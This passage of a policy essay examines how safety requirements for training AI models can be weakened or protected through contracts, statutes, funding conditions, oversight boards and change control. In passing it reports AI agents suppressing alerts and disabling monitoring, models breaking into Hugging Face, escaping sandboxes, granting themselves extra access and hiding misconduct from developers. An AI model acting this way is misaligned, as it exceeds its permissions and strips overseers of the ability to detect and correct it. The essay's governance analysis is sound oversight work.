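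Her criticism applies equally to limits that safety advocates like. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was also a private term that no legislature had voted on, and Anthropic could have dropped it in the next negotiation.

The government's argument is strongest for military operations, where a supplier's refusal could interfere with a lawful order. It is weaker for safety requirements in training. A rule that a monitor must read every training episode does not dictate commanders' decisions, and it protects people who have no connection with the military. An elected government might still decide that a national emergency justifies a less careful training run. It should then have to defend that decision publicly, which it can avoid if an official and a developer agree to remove the requirement from the contract.

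### Changing or ending the contract

Under an ordinary negotiated contract, a US government agency can order changes within the general scope of the work without the contractor's agreement, a power that private customers rarely obtain. The contractor must keep working and can ask for a price adjustment. Suppose an agency is paying a developer to train a model with full monitoring, and then orders it to monitor only one episode in five. The developer would normally have to comply unless the change took the work outside the contract's scope. The agency might also be entitled to a lower price, since the change would save computing power.

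Under the standard terms for commercial products, by contrast, changes need the written agreement of both sides, so a developer selling an existing model can refuse to remove a safeguard. The agency can respond by terminating the contract for its own convenience, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. It normally pays for work already done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the developer expected.

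Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", so the two sides could negotiate who could change or end it and how to resolve disputes. A developer whose product the government badly wants could use this freedom to require the developer's consent to any change, but one with less bargaining power could end up with fewer protections than under an ordinary contract.

The government tends to have the advantage while a dispute is unresolved. Under the ordinary rules, contractors must usually keep working and seek compensation later, and a decision can take months or years. American courts also generally cannot order the federal government to perform a contract, and award money instead. The invented Safety Trustee in the specimen clause might persuade a court to stop a private customer and developer from training without the monitor, but it would be much less likely to get an order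 making a federal agency keep its promise.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the Pentagon would already have used the system in the prohibited way. Leaving may also be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Trump had also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

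### Sovereign acts and the Winstar case

A government is a party to its contracts and also makes the law. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the United States is not liable as a contracting party for the effects of public and general measures it takes as a government. Howard and Versweyveld cite *Conner Bros. v. Geren*, a 2008 decision in which an appeals court treated this rule as part of every government contract.

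The doctrine depends on whether the measure is general. If Congress rationed electricity for all data centres during an emergency, a developer probably could not make its agency customer pay for the resulting delay to safety tests. The government would find it much harder to call a law general if Congress passed it to release one agency from its promises to one developer.

The Supreme Court considered the limits of these protections in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During a banking crisis, federal regulators had encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the merged institutions became insolvent. Their contracts required them to comply with applicable law, a requirement that Howard and Versweyveld compare to the wording of OpenAI's contract. The court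 took "applicable law" to mean the law as it changed over time, so the contracts did not keep the old rules in force.

Howard and Versweyveld use the case mainly to show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. But the court held, by seven votes to two, that the government was liable to the institutions for breaking its promises. A government can therefore agree to bear the cost of a change in the law while keeping the power to make it.

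A right to damages when the law changes would give a bank useful protection but would do little to preserve a safety requirement. If a new law ended a monitoring programme, the developer could claim its losses, but it might have none if it was glad to save the cost of monitoring. The government could also decide to pay damages to get its model sooner.

### Compulsion and repeal

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not, so neither court had to decide whether the Act could have forced the company to supply Claude without limits. Supplying an existing model on different terms is a smaller demand than retraining it to stop refusing requests, and a court might allow the first but not the second. Lin noted that using the Act would have meant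 treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before the government declared it a threat.

An order under the Act could weaken safety in a training programme even if it did not mention safety. A developer ordered to deliver a model by a certain date might skip tests to comply. The Act generally protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying such orders, so a customer or trustee with a contractual right to those tests might recover nothing.

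A legislature can also change the law that a safety requirement depends on. In 1867, Mississippi gave a company a charter to run a lottery, and a year later it banned lotteries. The company argued that its charter was a contract, but the Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Mississippi* that a state cannot bargain away its power to regulate for the public welfare. Legislatures generally cannot stop their successors from repealing ordinary statutes either.

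This flexibility can also help safety. If a government could permanently promise developers light regulation in exchange for investment, a later legislature could not respond to a serious accident with stricter rules. A legislature that can remove a monitoring rule can also impose one on a company that was promised there would be none.

### What restrains a government better

Lin's ruling relied on the Constitution and federal statutes, which an agency cannot change by renegotiating a contract. A legislature can protect a safety requirement in the same way, by writing it into law. For example, it could prohibit any agency from training a large model, or paying for one, unless a monitor reads every training episode. The agency and the developer could not then agree to have the monitor read fewer episodes.

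The form of a rule determines who can weaken it and how publicly they must do so. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

| Form of the rule | Who can weaken it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Department policy | The head of the department | Issue a new policy |
| Contract | The parties, or sometimes the agency alone | Sign an amendment or order a change |
| Regulation | The agency responsible for it | Publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons |
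| Condition on annual funding | The legislature | Pass a different condition, or let the old one lapse |
| Statute | The legislature | Pass an amendment or a repeal |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to publish its proposal to relax the rule on plant changes, so opponents could object before it took effect. The Pentagon's new approach to AI contracts was a department policy rather than a regulation, so Hegseth could set it with a memo.

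How well a statute protects a requirement depends on its wording. Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered the same company and largely the same conduct, but one definition referred to an adversary who might "subvert" a system and the other to any person who might "manipulate" a product. A statute that sets the required monitoring rate and lets a named body approve an equally protective replacement is therefore safer.

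Procedural conditions also help, because courts can check compliance with them more easily than they can review an official's judgment of a security risk. Under section 3252, Hegseth had to explain in writing why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and notify Congress. Lin found no record that the Pentagon had considered any alternatives, and the department conceded that it had made procedural errors. A safety statute could similarly require an agency to compare the risks with and without a waiver and send the comparison to legislators before the waiver begins. Without such conditions, a national security exception could be used so broadly that the rule would have little effect.

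Someone must also be able to enforce the statute. Anthropic could sue because the designation threatened it with billions of dollars in lost revenue. But if an agency and a developer both want less monitoring, neither will complain, and a member of the public may be unable to show the personal harm that American courts usually require. The statute could therefore give a permanent board the power to inspect the programme and refuse changes.

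Legislators can also act before harm occurs by controlling spending. Congress can forbid an agency to spend any of its budget on a training run that lacks a specified safeguard. Federal officials may not spend money that Congress has not made available for the purpose, and they can face discipline or prosecution if they knowingly exceed the limits on their funds. They may therefore be less willing to break a spending limit than to amend a contract.

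Congress can also release money in stages. If it withheld most of a programme's budget until an inspector had confirmed that the monitor was working, the agency would have its own reason to insist on the monitor, because it could not finish the model without the money.

Conditions on annual funding usually expire with the budget. This gives legislators a regular chance to replace an outdated safeguard, but they can also weaken a requirement by doing nothing. A permanent statute avoids that problem, and legislators can use both by setting the requirement in the statute and withholding money in each budget from programmes that do not meet it. Funding conditions have little force over a developer that pays for its own training and sells the government only the finished model. A legislature could forbid agencies to buy models trained without the safeguard, but a developer with enough private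 customers could forgo those sales.

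## Oversight bodies that must approve a weakening

A legislature can give a permanent board the power to refuse changes to a safety requirement, and a company can set up something similar for itself. How much protection the board offers depends on its powers and on who controls its members. In the invented example of the training monitor, suppose the developer again wants to monitor only 20% of episodes. Five questions help show what an oversight body could do about it:

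- What can it see? A body that receives only a summary may never learn the sampling rate.
- Can it delay the change? If so, full monitoring continues while the body asks for evidence.
- Can it refuse? A body that can only advise has to persuade someone who may want the savings.
- Who can override it? A refusal means little if the manager who wanted the change can set it aside.
- Who can dismiss its members? Anyone who can replace them has no need to override them.

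### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, after disbanding the team that studied how to control highly capable AI. In September it made the committee an independent part of its board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman gave up his seat on the committee. Company leaders had to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

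These powers were an internal matter until October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, made them a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and it wanted a corporate form that would make it easier to raise money. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". An official can therefore enforce OpenAI's promises on the public's behalf.

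The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors, although its stake in the company is only about 26%, according to KPBS (2025). OpenAI also made several promises about the committee, most of them to both states:

- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
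- On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.

The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the company's safety committee a right of approval. This goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company's leaders make decisions and the committee oversees them. The memorandum covers safety practices in development and deployment, so the committee should be able to refuse a cut in monitoring during training. But the right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, and the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much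 needed its approval then.

The memorandum's explicit power to halt covers only releases. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a power over releases would not have stopped them. In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment. It added that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not specify how many decisions the committee considers before they take effect.

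The committee also has limited information about the company. Its chair is entitled to what the company's board receives, but that does not help if managers keep a problem from the board. The foundation's board gave the committee its powers by resolution and could presumably change them. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to those powers. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for this, although a change of control requires 21 days' notice. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would break OpenAI's promise that the committee will keep it. A less obvious change, such as sending the committee only the riskiest models, might require no more than a letter to the attorney general.

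Neither OpenAI nor California's attorney general can end their memorandum alone, and the attorney general can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The attorney general therefore does part of the Safety Trustee's job in the specimen contract clause. However, OpenAI and a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum without anyone else's consent.

The memorandum does not restrict who can replace the committee's members. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the three members other than Kolter also sit on OpenAI's board. Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board. The other directors could serve on both boards, with annual training on their duties.

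The committee's record is mostly secret. Kolter said the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until particular safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, nevertheless counted the committee's power and the rule about considering only the mission as "silver linings".

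### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had negotiated the memorandum, sued both OpenAI and the foundation. He alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous but tested them without adequate supervision, in an environment he calls "flawed and exploitable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

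No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards OpenAI had produced since July.

Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. It is unclear whether he also thinks OpenAI has broken the memorandum. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI had urged him to revisit the memorandum. If Bonta wins, the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The company would then need the court's permission to relax the safeguards in that order. This requirement would protect them better than OpenAI's own framework or a committee whose members it helps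 choose.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold a special class of shares. The shares let them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so management cannot simply dismiss them. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

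Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework let the board approve or refuse changes to the policy, including any that weakened it, after consulting the trust. Under that rule, the February 2026 rewrite that ended the commitment to pause needed the board's approval but not the trust's.

The trustees have since gained a say in decisions that rely on marginal risk, and can request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Their strongest power is still to replace directors. Replacing directors could work against a board that repeatedly weakens its safety policy, but it is a clumsy way to stop one edit, and a training run could finish before a new director arrived. Giving the trustees a vote on every weakening would be simpler, but people with no responsibility for Anthropic's finances could then block a change its management thought urgent.

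### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI safety or the inner workings of models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

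According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives each firm what it needs for its assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

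Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

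These terms are fairly good for finding out what happened. They would let Apollo discover that OpenAI had cut its monitoring, for example, and probably report it. But evaluators cannot delay or refuse such a cut, and OpenAI could make one the week after they leave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of organisations but argues that access tailored to each assessment falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

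OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee, and the four assessments give outsiders some of an auditor's access. A company could meet the terms as reported with an auditor that sees only what management selects and a committee that meets twice a year, and nobody could sue the company for this because the accord is voluntary.

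### Publishing how often leaders overrode objections

An oversight body that cannot block a weakening may still discourage it if other people learn that leaders ignored the body's advice. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, posted by a former Google DeepMind employee on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposes such a body. The proposal covers how governments use a company's models, not how the company trains them, but much of the procedure would work for both.

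The body's seven members would be four AI researchers, two people from the department that sells to governments, and one person with separate expertise, such as a lawyer. It would review sensitive contracts before the company signed them, normally within ten business days. If it found that a contract broke the company's standards, the deal would pause until the chief scientist or chief executive either began to fix the problem or explained in writing why the company would go ahead anyway.

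Each year, the body would tell all staff in the company's AI units how many times leaders had gone ahead despite an objection, and whether the body still disagreed after hearing their reasons. It would not reveal the contracts or the arguments. If at least six of the seven members maintained an objection, they would send it to a committee of the company's board. If the contract broke the rule on weapons and human control, five members would be enough to send the objection.

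The body is designed to be hard to dismantle quietly because Google dropped principles it had adopted in 2018. The company would have to give staff 30 days' notice before closing the body or cutting its budget, and disclose any unresolved objections. Leaving seats empty or restricting the body's access to contracts would require the same notice.

The proposal does give the body one veto, over removing or altering the monitoring that detects prohibited uses, on the grounds that every other form of oversight depends on it. By the same reasoning, a developer could require independent consent to weaken the monitor in a training programme, even if its oversight body had only an advisory role on other matters.

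A count of overrides takes little work to produce and reveals no secrets, but it is easy to misread. Zero overrides might mean that leaders always followed the body's advice, or that they had appointed people who never objected. The annual report would help by also giving the number of contracts reviewed and the findings in each category, but it would not distinguish an override of a minor objection from one that removed the company's most important safeguard. The report would go only to employees, so regulators and customers would see it only if someone leaked it.

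Another weakness is that the contract can go ahead if the body neither objects nor asks for more time within ten business days. This deadline was meant to avoid slowing down sales. For a change to a training safeguard, silence should count as refusal, especially since members would have to spend only a fifth of their time on this work.

### A board created by Congress

A government that ran its own AI project could write stronger powers into law. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to reduce the risks if the United States took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence. She takes no position on whether it should, and bases her design partly on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

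The proposal centres on a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or reject major steps, and the board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. It would judge technical safety but not decide how the country should use AI in a military or diplomatic dispute.

The team building a model would have to present a safety case to the board at four checkpoints:

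1. before pre-training, once the team has finished its plans;
2. after pre-training and before post-training;
3. before staff use the model internally, with the option of approving only some uses;
4. before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

The project could continue past a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The team would have to show that the next step was safe, so inconclusive evidence would normally prevent it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a watertight case that it is safe, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that set up the project to beat a rival might find pauses very hard to accept.

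The supermajority rule also applies to restarting training after a pause. She suggests a simple majority for decisions that carry less risk and are easier to reverse, such as adopting new tests or changing what technical teams must report. Relaxing the voting rule for these decisions is a mistake if the aim is to prevent gradual weakening, because a board could approve an easier test by a narrow majority and then find the next safety case more convincing, although the model was no safer.

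Suppose the board has five members, no more than three from one party, and a supermajority means at least two-thirds. Approving internal use would take four votes, so at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. But that party's three members could loosen the reporting rules by themselves. Congress could require four votes to weaken a test or a reporting rule and three to strengthen one.

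The checkpoints can also miss safeguards being weakened between them. A team might win approval with a safety case that relies on full monitoring, then cut the monitoring halfway through pre-training, when the next checkpoint could be weeks away. The law should require the board to review a safety case again whenever someone proposes to weaken a safeguard the case relies on.

### Auditors and the power to halt a run

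Hastings-Woodhouse would add two teams inside the project. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Its leader could be a special inspector general, a type of official the US government has appointed to scrutinise individual programmes such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and several steps ahead.

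Hastings-Woodhouse separates the team that estimates the risk from the people who decide what to do about it. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that combining the two jobs can distort estimates of risk. It did not recommend entirely separate staff, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separation in this case, with weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch.

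Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger, for instance because the model was trying to escape its sandbox. They would contact one designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people.

The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the concern sooner, the board would decide whether training could resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated person, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks.

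There are precedents for giving junior staff this power. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. A spy or a disgruntled employee could, however, disrupt the project by raising false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but doubts that this would be fast enough in every emergency. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour limits the damage from a false alarm while still allowing an immediate stop.

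This power is best suited to sudden danger, such as when an engineer finds that someone has switched off the monitor. An engineer who thought 80% monitoring was too low would need a slower procedure, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three people, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, considers the objection, and the employee can appeal. A representative can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. The procedure also creates a record of warnings like the one Roger Boisjoly gave about the shuttle's seals.

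### The two nuclear bodies

The board's design draws on two US nuclear bodies with similar membership but very different powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners. It can refuse a licence and makes rules that operators of civilian plants must obey. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The department must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them.

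The president chooses the members of both bodies, and the Senate confirms them. The defence board has up to five members, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. The law that established the NRC doesn't require commissioners to have any particular level of expertise.

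A recommendation can still be useful because the energy secretary's answers to the defence board are normally public, apart from classified material, so a refusal to fix a hazard leaves a record that Congress can follow up. But this is slow and depends on someone in Congress caring. If an AI project wanted to cut its monitoring in the last weeks of a training run, it could reject the advice and finish the run before any hearing. This is a strong reason to give an AI board the NRC's power to refuse, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

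The table applies the five questions to the existing bodies and the two proposals.

| Body | What it can see | Can it delay? | Can it refuse? | Who can override it | Who can dismiss its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Through its chair, what the company's board sees | Yes | Releases, yes; training, unclear | Probably the foundation's board, with notice to California | The undertakings do not specify |
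| Anthropic's trust | Outside reviews of Risk Reports, on request | Only decisions based on marginal risk | Only decisions based on marginal risk | A large supermajority of stockholders can change its powers | Trustees choose their successors |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Models, data and staff, as each assessment requires | No | No | They make no binding decisions | OpenAI can decline to renew their agreements |
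| Proposed company review body | Contracts and plans for using the models | Yes, briefly | Only changes to monitoring | The chief scientist or chief executive | The chief scientist, with written reasons |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Data centres, information and staff | Yes | Yes | Congress, by changing the law | The president, if it follows the nuclear model |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators' records and plants | Yes | Yes | Congress or the courts | The president |
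| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The department's facilities | No | No | The energy secretary can reject its advice | The president |

### Capture and dismissal

A body with strong powers may not use them if it is captured, meaning that its members come to share the interests of the organisation they oversee. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values. OpenAI has since paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety. The company is therefore willing to delay a launch, but this does not show that its committee made it do so.

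OpenAI's best answer to the risk of a captured committee is the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters. This should stop them from approving a weaker safeguard simply to raise profits. But they could still reason that OpenAI must keep up with less careful rivals for humanity's sake, which is the argument behind the marginal risk clause in its framework. A captured committee could approve almost any weakening on that basis and sincerely believe it was serving the mission.

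The Alignment Forum proposal addresses capture by giving researchers most of the seats and barring members from reviewing their own team's contracts. Its author gave the sales side two seats to make the plan acceptable to the company. But the chief scientist would still appoint every member. A developer could reduce this risk by having an outside organisation nominate candidates, as the National Academy of Sciences does for the defence board.

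Dismissing members is a more direct method. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without stating a cause, although the law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as the grounds for removal. A board modelled on the NRC would be vulnerable in the same way. Its remaining members might also become more cautious about refusing the president's requests, and a count of overrides would not capture that caution.

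People without the formal power to dismiss a company's overseers can still push them out. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then lost their seats. No public confrontation of that kind has yet tested the committee's power to halt a release.

Fixed terms and public reasons for dismissal discourage the removal of members but cannot prevent it. A rule on vacancies may help more. Under the Alignment Forum proposal, sensitive new contracts must wait if the body has fewer than four members. A similar rule for an AI board would keep existing safeguards in place until it had enough members to vote. Dismissing members would then delay the weakening the president or company wanted, unless they could quickly appoint more agreeable replacements.

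### Withheld information

An oversight body can refuse only the changes it knows about. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and the managers who reviewed Challenger's readiness did not know about the launch constraint on its seals. OpenAI's committee could face the same problem, because its chair's rights of access depend on what reaches the company's board.

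Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the board several independent sources of information. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals (such as quarterly), each time they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous capabilities. The same reports would go to the board, the auditors and the risk team, so no single manager could hold them back. For urgent warnings, she suggests a system like the one US agencies use to alert the president to national security threats. In its first year, that system cut the time intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

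Secrecy laws can obstruct even a well-designed reporting system. Under the Alignment Forum proposal, two or three members of the oversight body with security clearance would examine classified contracts and give the other members an unclassified summary. If the others doubted the summary, they could send another cleared reviewer. The annual report would state how often secrecy had prevented a full review. These measures would only partly solve the problem, because the government would still decide who received clearance.

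Models can also hide information. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In such a case, managers could tell the committee everything they knew and it would still be misinformed. Inspectors therefore need to test the monitoring system directly, for example by planting harmful episodes, rather than rely on its reports.

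### Scarce expertise

Few people can judge whether a safety case for an advanced model is sound, and many of them work for AI developers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against assuming that a good record in machine learning is enough to qualify someone. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how serious respondents thought the risks were, so the qualifications required of board members could largely determine how cautious the board is.

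She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. The pool is small, though, and METR now has an agreement with OpenAI. A board member from METR might have to judge work that former colleagues had assessed, or withdraw from the vote. A government could train its own specialists over several years, but a project that started next year would have to rely on people who are already qualified.

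With the board's approval, AI systems might help estimate risks, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. It would be unwise to use the project's own models for the most important judgments, because a model trying to deceive its developers would have a reason to make the next step look safe.

### National emergency

A requirement for board approval is hardest to uphold when a government says it has no time for the board. The government might say that a rival state is about to build a more powerful model, and that waiting for another safety case would be more dangerous than skipping it. This could be true, but it would be hard to check because the evidence would probably be secret and the officials presenting it would be the ones who wanted to continue.

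In 1945, the Manhattan Project had an Interim Committee to advise the president on nuclear matters. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb against Japan and signed petitions or reports against it, to no effect. Hastings-Woodhouse responds by making experts full members of her board with binding votes. She also tries to separate technical safety from strategy, so the board would decide how dangerous a model was and other officials would decide how to deal with the rival.

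She admits that the distinction is not sharp, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk the board will tolerate. It is still useful because, if the board found that a model was likely to escape human control, the government would have to argue for continuing despite that danger and could not simply redefine the model as safe.

No design can stop a president and Congress who agree to suspend the board. But the law can make suspension harder to abuse by requiring a vote of Congress within a few days, ending the exemption automatically, and keeping the auditors in place during the suspension. In the training monitor example, an emergency order might let the project continue without waiting for the monitor's results. The order should still require staff to save every log, so that the monitor could check them later and the board could decide whether to let anyone use the model.

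## Change control when the software changes every day

Staff at a nuclear plant usually know when they are making a change that may need approval, because replacing a pump takes planning, parts and a crew. In an AI development programme, an engineer can weaken a safeguard by editing one line of a settings file, perhaps without knowing that the safeguard depends on that line.

### Why methods from reactors and spacecraft fit badly

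A reactor operator compares each proposed change with a safety report that describes a finished plant. An AI training programme has no finished system to compare against, because its developer keeps changing the data, code, settings and training environments (the practice tasks and the code that scores the model's attempts). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but the volume still makes change control difficult because any of those lines might affect a safeguard.

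AI developers often learn the effect of a change only after they have trained a model with it, whereas engineers can predict fairly well what a thicker pipe will do before they install it. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had screened the training environments before training and fixed numerous faults, but had missed some. Monitoring during training then detected behaviour loosely like the model's later misconduct, and staff could not tell how it would carry over to real use. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when staff first used it internally.

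OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use and that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. An assessor asked to approve that model's training beforehand could only have made a forecast, based on the same incomplete tests.

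It can even be unclear whether a change strengthens or weakens safety. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training environments that penalise the model for conduct such as giving itself more access than it should have. This looks like a strengthening, which one manager could approve, but penalising bad conduct can also teach a model to hide it. Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving no reward for completing the task in those environments, so that the model gained nothing from misbehaving more covertly. Whether that worked depends on how the trained model behaves, which no reviewer could have determined from the code.

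A settings change can also stop a requirement from being met, even if nobody has amended the requirement. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. Staff noticed the fault because the jobs stopped. Suppose a similar flag prevented the monitor in the earlier invented example from receiving one type of log. No job would crash, and the monitor would correctly report that it had reviewed every episode it received, although the baseline would still require it to review every episode.

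### Ten changes that each pass the test

Suppose the invented developer lets its teams make a change without independent approval if the change raises the estimated risk of an undetected harmful action by less than 10%. Over several months, a team makes ten changes. It shortens the logs that the monitor reads, adds a website to the list the model may visit, raises the alert score slightly, and so on. Each change raises the risk by 9% compared with the version just before it, so each one passes. Together they give:

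total risk = 1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 times the original

| Changes made so far | Risk compared with the previous version | Risk compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.37 |

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. The nuclear rule on minimal increases has the same weakness.

The remedy is to compare every change with the original baseline. Under the same 10% limit, the first change would pass, but the second would go to the approving body because it would bring the total increase to about 19%. The approving body might well accept the second and third changes, but it would see the running total each time.

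This comparison also takes much less testing to make reliably. Suppose an undetected harmful action occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes at the start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% increase at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to test about 2 million episodes with each version. Detecting the accumulated increase takes about 14,000 per version. A team that compares each version with last week's could truthfully report ten times in a row that it had found no significant difference.

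This requires the developer to keep the original monitor, settings and tests in working order. They also go out of date. If the model gains a new ability after a year, the old tests may not cover it, and the approving body will have to set a new baseline. It should record the accumulated increase at that point, because otherwise the count would restart from zero.

Comparing each change separately with the original system can still miss risks that changes create together. One team might let the model use a new tool, whose output the monitor reads. Another team might set the monitor to skip that output because it is long and expensive to process, reasoning that the model in the original system cannot use the tool. Each change adds almost nothing to the risk when measured separately against the original, but together they give the model a channel that nobody monitors. The developer therefore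 needs to test the whole current system against the original at regular intervals, as well as testing each change.

### How much human reviewers can read

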